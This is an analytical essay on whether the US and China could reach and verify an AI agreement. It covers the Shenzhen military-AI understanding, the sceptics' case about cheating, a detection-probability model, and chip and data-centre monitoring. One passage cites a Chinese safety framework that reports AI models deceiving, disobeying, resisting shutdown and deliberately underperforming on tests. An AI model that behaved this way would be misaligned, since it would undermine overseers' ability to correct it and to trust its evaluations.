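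The understanding reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is even looser. Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, while the Chinese account mentioned only human control of AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent also stated two different rules. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target during an attack approved by a general would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government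 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement sets out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement.

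Dialogues like these can end abruptly. After one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, China declined to hold another, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. The AI talks have survived one test so far. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Xi met Trump three days later even though two Chinese ministries had objected.

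By early December, neither government appeared to have said whether the AI exchange due in November had taken place separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

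### The sceptical argument

Some American analysts would be glad if Chan turned out to be right. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports the talks but warns in *AI Dialogue with China* against letting them lead to binding limits. Combined with the distrust of China that McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg express, its argument runs as follows:

1. China breaks agreements when others are unlikely to catch it.
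2. Outsiders cannot easily check limits on AI.
3. A country that secretly broke such limits would gain a large advantage.
4. An agreement would therefore restrain only the side that kept it.

The R Street Institute bases its case on two historical failures, neither of them Chinese. Japan left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and built warships freely, while its rivals had spent years designing fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge arsenal. The institute adds South Africa and Iraq as secret violators, although Iraq had signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991. Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so it is an example of withdrawal rather than cheating.

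China's record only partly supports the claim that it cheats when others are unlikely to notice. Some of its clearest breaches, such as the Hong Kong security law and the shortfall in Phase One purchases, were public. It also seems to have stopped directly helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, even though nobody inspects Chinese exports. The claim gets more support from the Ministry of State Security's thefts from foreign companies, which probably broke the cyber pledge, and from disputed allegations about nuclear testing and biological research. These cases can't refute the claim, because nobody knows how many breaches went undetected. They show more clearly that China abandons commitments that have become burdensome. That is a bad sign for an AI agreement, because a serious limit on frontier AI would be burdensome from the start.

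Whether outsiders can check compliance with an AI limit depends on what it restricts. The R Street Institute writes that AI has no "equivalent of naval tonnage", and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. That is mostly true of a ban on a line of research. It is also true of the Shenzhen understanding, because a software update could remove the human from a weapon's decisions without any visible change. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to check, because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

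Cheating could bring a very large advantage, particularly in cyberattack and weapons design. The size of that advantage depends on how far the cheating government could get before others noticed, and on whether it could control what it had built. A government that expected superhuman AI to obey it would have far more reason to build it in secret than a government that expected to lose control of it. The institute's argument leaves out the risk that the cheating government would lose control of its own AI.

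Even if China cheated and hid it for a while, the United States would not necessarily be the only country restrained, because American intelligence agencies would keep watching and arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw. The institute's best answer is the Japanese example, since a country that has planned around a limit needs time to catch up, and in AI a delay of months could be serious. But China can make the same argument about the United States. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). The chip rule of 16 November probably looked to them like confirmation. Trump says he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so Washington might not accept the limits that China is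 suspected of planning to break.

### What Chinese statements prove

A common reply to the sceptics is that China has its own reasons to want limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, collected the evidence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 Xi called for constant work to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

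Speeches like these are weak evidence that China would accept limits on AI. It would probably call for international governance whether or not it meant to accept them, because the call makes it look responsible without binding it to anything. Xi's remark about militarization in the Spratlys shows how unreliable a general statement of intent can be. In the speeches MIRI quotes, China asks for a framework with broad agreement, usually under the United Nations, but does not propose a ceiling on training or invite inspectors into its data centres.

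The technical documents are better evidence, because Chinese engineers and regulators use them and there is less reason to write them for foreign approval. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version of its safety framework. The framework warned that AI was trending towards "recursive self-improvement" and might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. These documents suggest that people inside the Chinese system take loss of control seriously, though a standards body does not decide whether China races to build advanced AI.

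MIRI also quotes scientists such as Yi Zeng, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. He and Xue Lan, whom MIRI also quotes, help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. They may influence officials, as Johnston thinks arms control specialists once did, but they do not control the army or the AI companies.

The survey includes only encouraging statements and does not compare them with China's conduct. It traces China's interest in AI governance to a 2017 government plan, which also set a goal for China to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. China appears sincere about both governing AI and leading in it. A country can fear losing control of AI but fear falling behind more, as many American officials seem to.

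China could provide more convincing evidence by acting to its own disadvantage, such as by reporting an embarrassing AI accident over the new channel or letting foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start, since describing a test reveals much less than sharing its results.

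### How likely detection has to be

A simple model shows why the stakes matter so much. Suppose cheating brings a gain G, and that discovery brings a loss L through sanctions, retaliation or the collapse of the agreement. If p is the probability that others discover the cheating, a calculating state does better by complying when:

p × L > G

If a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught, complying is the better choice only when the chance of detection exceeds 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes the state cares only about gains and losses. The model is still useful for showing which changes make an agreement harder to sustain.

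| Situation | Gain from cheating | Expected loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic example | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Large gain from AI | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Decisive gain from AI | 50 | 40 | No level is enough |
| Others punish only half the breaches they find | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Secret project also endangers the cheat | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

If the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 30, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 25% to 75%. If the gain exceeds 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating, and only a heavier penalty or a smaller gain would help. This is the strongest part of the sceptics' case, and it explains why China's compliance in low-stakes cases predicts little about AI. A state that complies when cheating would gain it 2 has shown only that it thought the chance of detection was above 5%. With the same inspectors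 and the same attitude to promises, that state might cheat if the gain were 30.

The row on punishment reflects American restraint in cases such as the Iran sanctions, which spared China's large banks. If Beijing expected similar restraint over AI, it would expect to lose less by cheating, so inspectors would have to detect violations more reliably to deter it.

The last row represents the Chinese interest that MIRI describes. If a secret project adds a 10% risk of a disaster in which the cheat would lose 50, the expected loss is 5. The gain from cheating then falls from 10 to 5, and the required detection rate halves. Persuading Chinese leaders that uncontrolled AI threatens China might therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would. The argument fails if they think the United States will build the same system anyway, because they would then face much of the danger whether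 or not they cheated.

Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would have to catch a cheat before it gained its advantage. If they have a 10% chance each year, their chance over three years is about 27%, which is above the 25% needed in the basic example, but a project that finished in one year would face only a 10% chance of being caught. Inspectors can also accuse an innocent country, as the United States did over the Yinhe. If an honest state had a 5% chance of being wrongly punished, it would gain less from complying, and the detection rate needed in the basic example would rise from 25% to 30%.

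### Three kinds of agreement

An AI agreement could take at least three forms: a pledge between leaders, a treaty without inspections, or a treaty that monitors chips and data centres. The precedents suggest that each would have different problems.

A leaders' pledge is the option nearest to what exists now, and its closest precedent is the 2015 promise on cyber theft. China would probably keep such a pledge while it required little of China and relations were reasonably good. The two governments would then argue about what it meant, as they already could over Shenzhen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A written list of those decisions would make the pledge more useful, even without inspectors. A pledge is still a poor way to limit the training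 of powerful models, since either side could ignore it for a long time before the other had proof.

A treaty without inspections would look more serious but might work no better. It would probably lead to the same stalemate as the Biological Weapons Convention, where China would submit its declarations on time and the United States would have suspicions that nobody else could check. AI would be less suited to such a treaty than biological weapons in one respect, because few armies have found those weapons very useful, while both countries want advanced AI for their economies and armed forces. The treaty could still set a standard that companies and other countries follow, but neither government could safely give up much in return for it.

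A treaty that monitored chips and data centres would most resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's record under that convention suggests it would cooperate with routine visits to declared sites, but provides little evidence about undeclared ones. China has not yet accepted intrusive inspection of anything it values as highly as frontier AI.

China's WTO tariff cuts are a better precedent for a commitment that demands a lot of China, because China got something valuable in return. An AI treaty might offer a similar reward, such as reliable access to advanced chips for monitored civilian data centres. But China may be starting to value that access less. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, but if it comes to need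 American chips less, Washington will have less to offer or threaten to withhold.

### What monitors could see

Monitoring chips and data centres is plausible but unproven. Large sites are hard to hide. A hundred thousand advanced chips from 2024 draw roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But satellite images do not show what the chips are being used for, and the same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or forecast the weather.

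Inspectors would therefore need information from the machines or the people who run them. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six fairly independent methods of verification, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the necessary tools had not yet been built or properly tested. The two governments do not appear to have announced even a joint trial of such tools since then.

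An inspectorate would also have to know how many chips each country has. Washington probably lacks a full count, since American investigators are looking into possible smuggling of advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the November rule exists because Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad. American companies also cannot build monitoring features into chips made in China. Beijing would have to order its own manufacturers to add them, and American experts would want to check the design for back doors, as Chinese experts would with Nvidia's.

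Smaller projects would be the hardest to find. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre. The most capable models have needed far more computing power, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability. Distilling a rival's model can also save effort. A treaty that capped computing power would have to lower the cap over time, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

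Both countries would also worry about theft. An inspector who could confirm what a model was for might learn how to copy it, and China's record of hacking gives American companies good reason to object to inspections. China's army would likewise object to foreigners in its computing centres. Devices that report only the amount and type of computing might protect these secrets, if both sides trusted the devices.

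On present knowledge, a few years of serious work on monitoring might make it risky to run a large secret training programme. Monitoring could not give much assurance about small projects or new training methods, and nobody knows whether the chance of detection would be 25% or 75%.

### Companies and provinces

Private companies do most frontier AI work in both countries, so a government could break an agreement by failing to control them. Their voluntary safety promises give some indication of how they behave when they have no legal duty.

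Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI was at first the only signatory from mainland China. The companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. Zhipu missed the deadline, but so did the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed more general domestic commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results.

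By the end of 2025 the main American developers had published frameworks and the leading Chinese companies apparently had not, though a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had. But the American companies were less reliable in practice than their frameworks suggest. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Companies in both countries have treated these promises as flexible when a product was ready. This supports the case for legal duties but does not show that Chinese companies would be worse at obeying them.

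Beijing has considerable power over its AI companies. Since August 2023 it has regulated generative AI services offered to the public, and developers of the more influential ones must register them and pass a security assessment. The rules exempt research and internal models that the public cannot use. A frontier AI agreement would mostly concern that exempt work, so China would need new laws and inspectors with different skills.

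Provinces could also undermine enforcement. Local governments compete to attract data centres and technology companies, so officials who want investment have a reason not to ask what the data centres are used for. As with pirated discs in the 1990s, Beijing would find a few large sites much easier to control than many small ones. The largest AI data centres are few, expensive and dependent on the power grid, but enforcement will become much harder if powerful models become cheap to train.

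An agreement could make it harder for Beijing to blame others by requiring each government to prevent forbidden work by anyone on its territory, as the chemical and biological treaties do. It could also require each side to investigate a named site within days and report what it found. China acted against illegal producers of CFC-11 after scientists traced the gas, but it let Li Fangwei trade for years after Washington named him. With a deadline, the other side would learn fairly soon whether China was acting on an AI case, as it did with CFC-11, or letting the work continue, as it did with Li.
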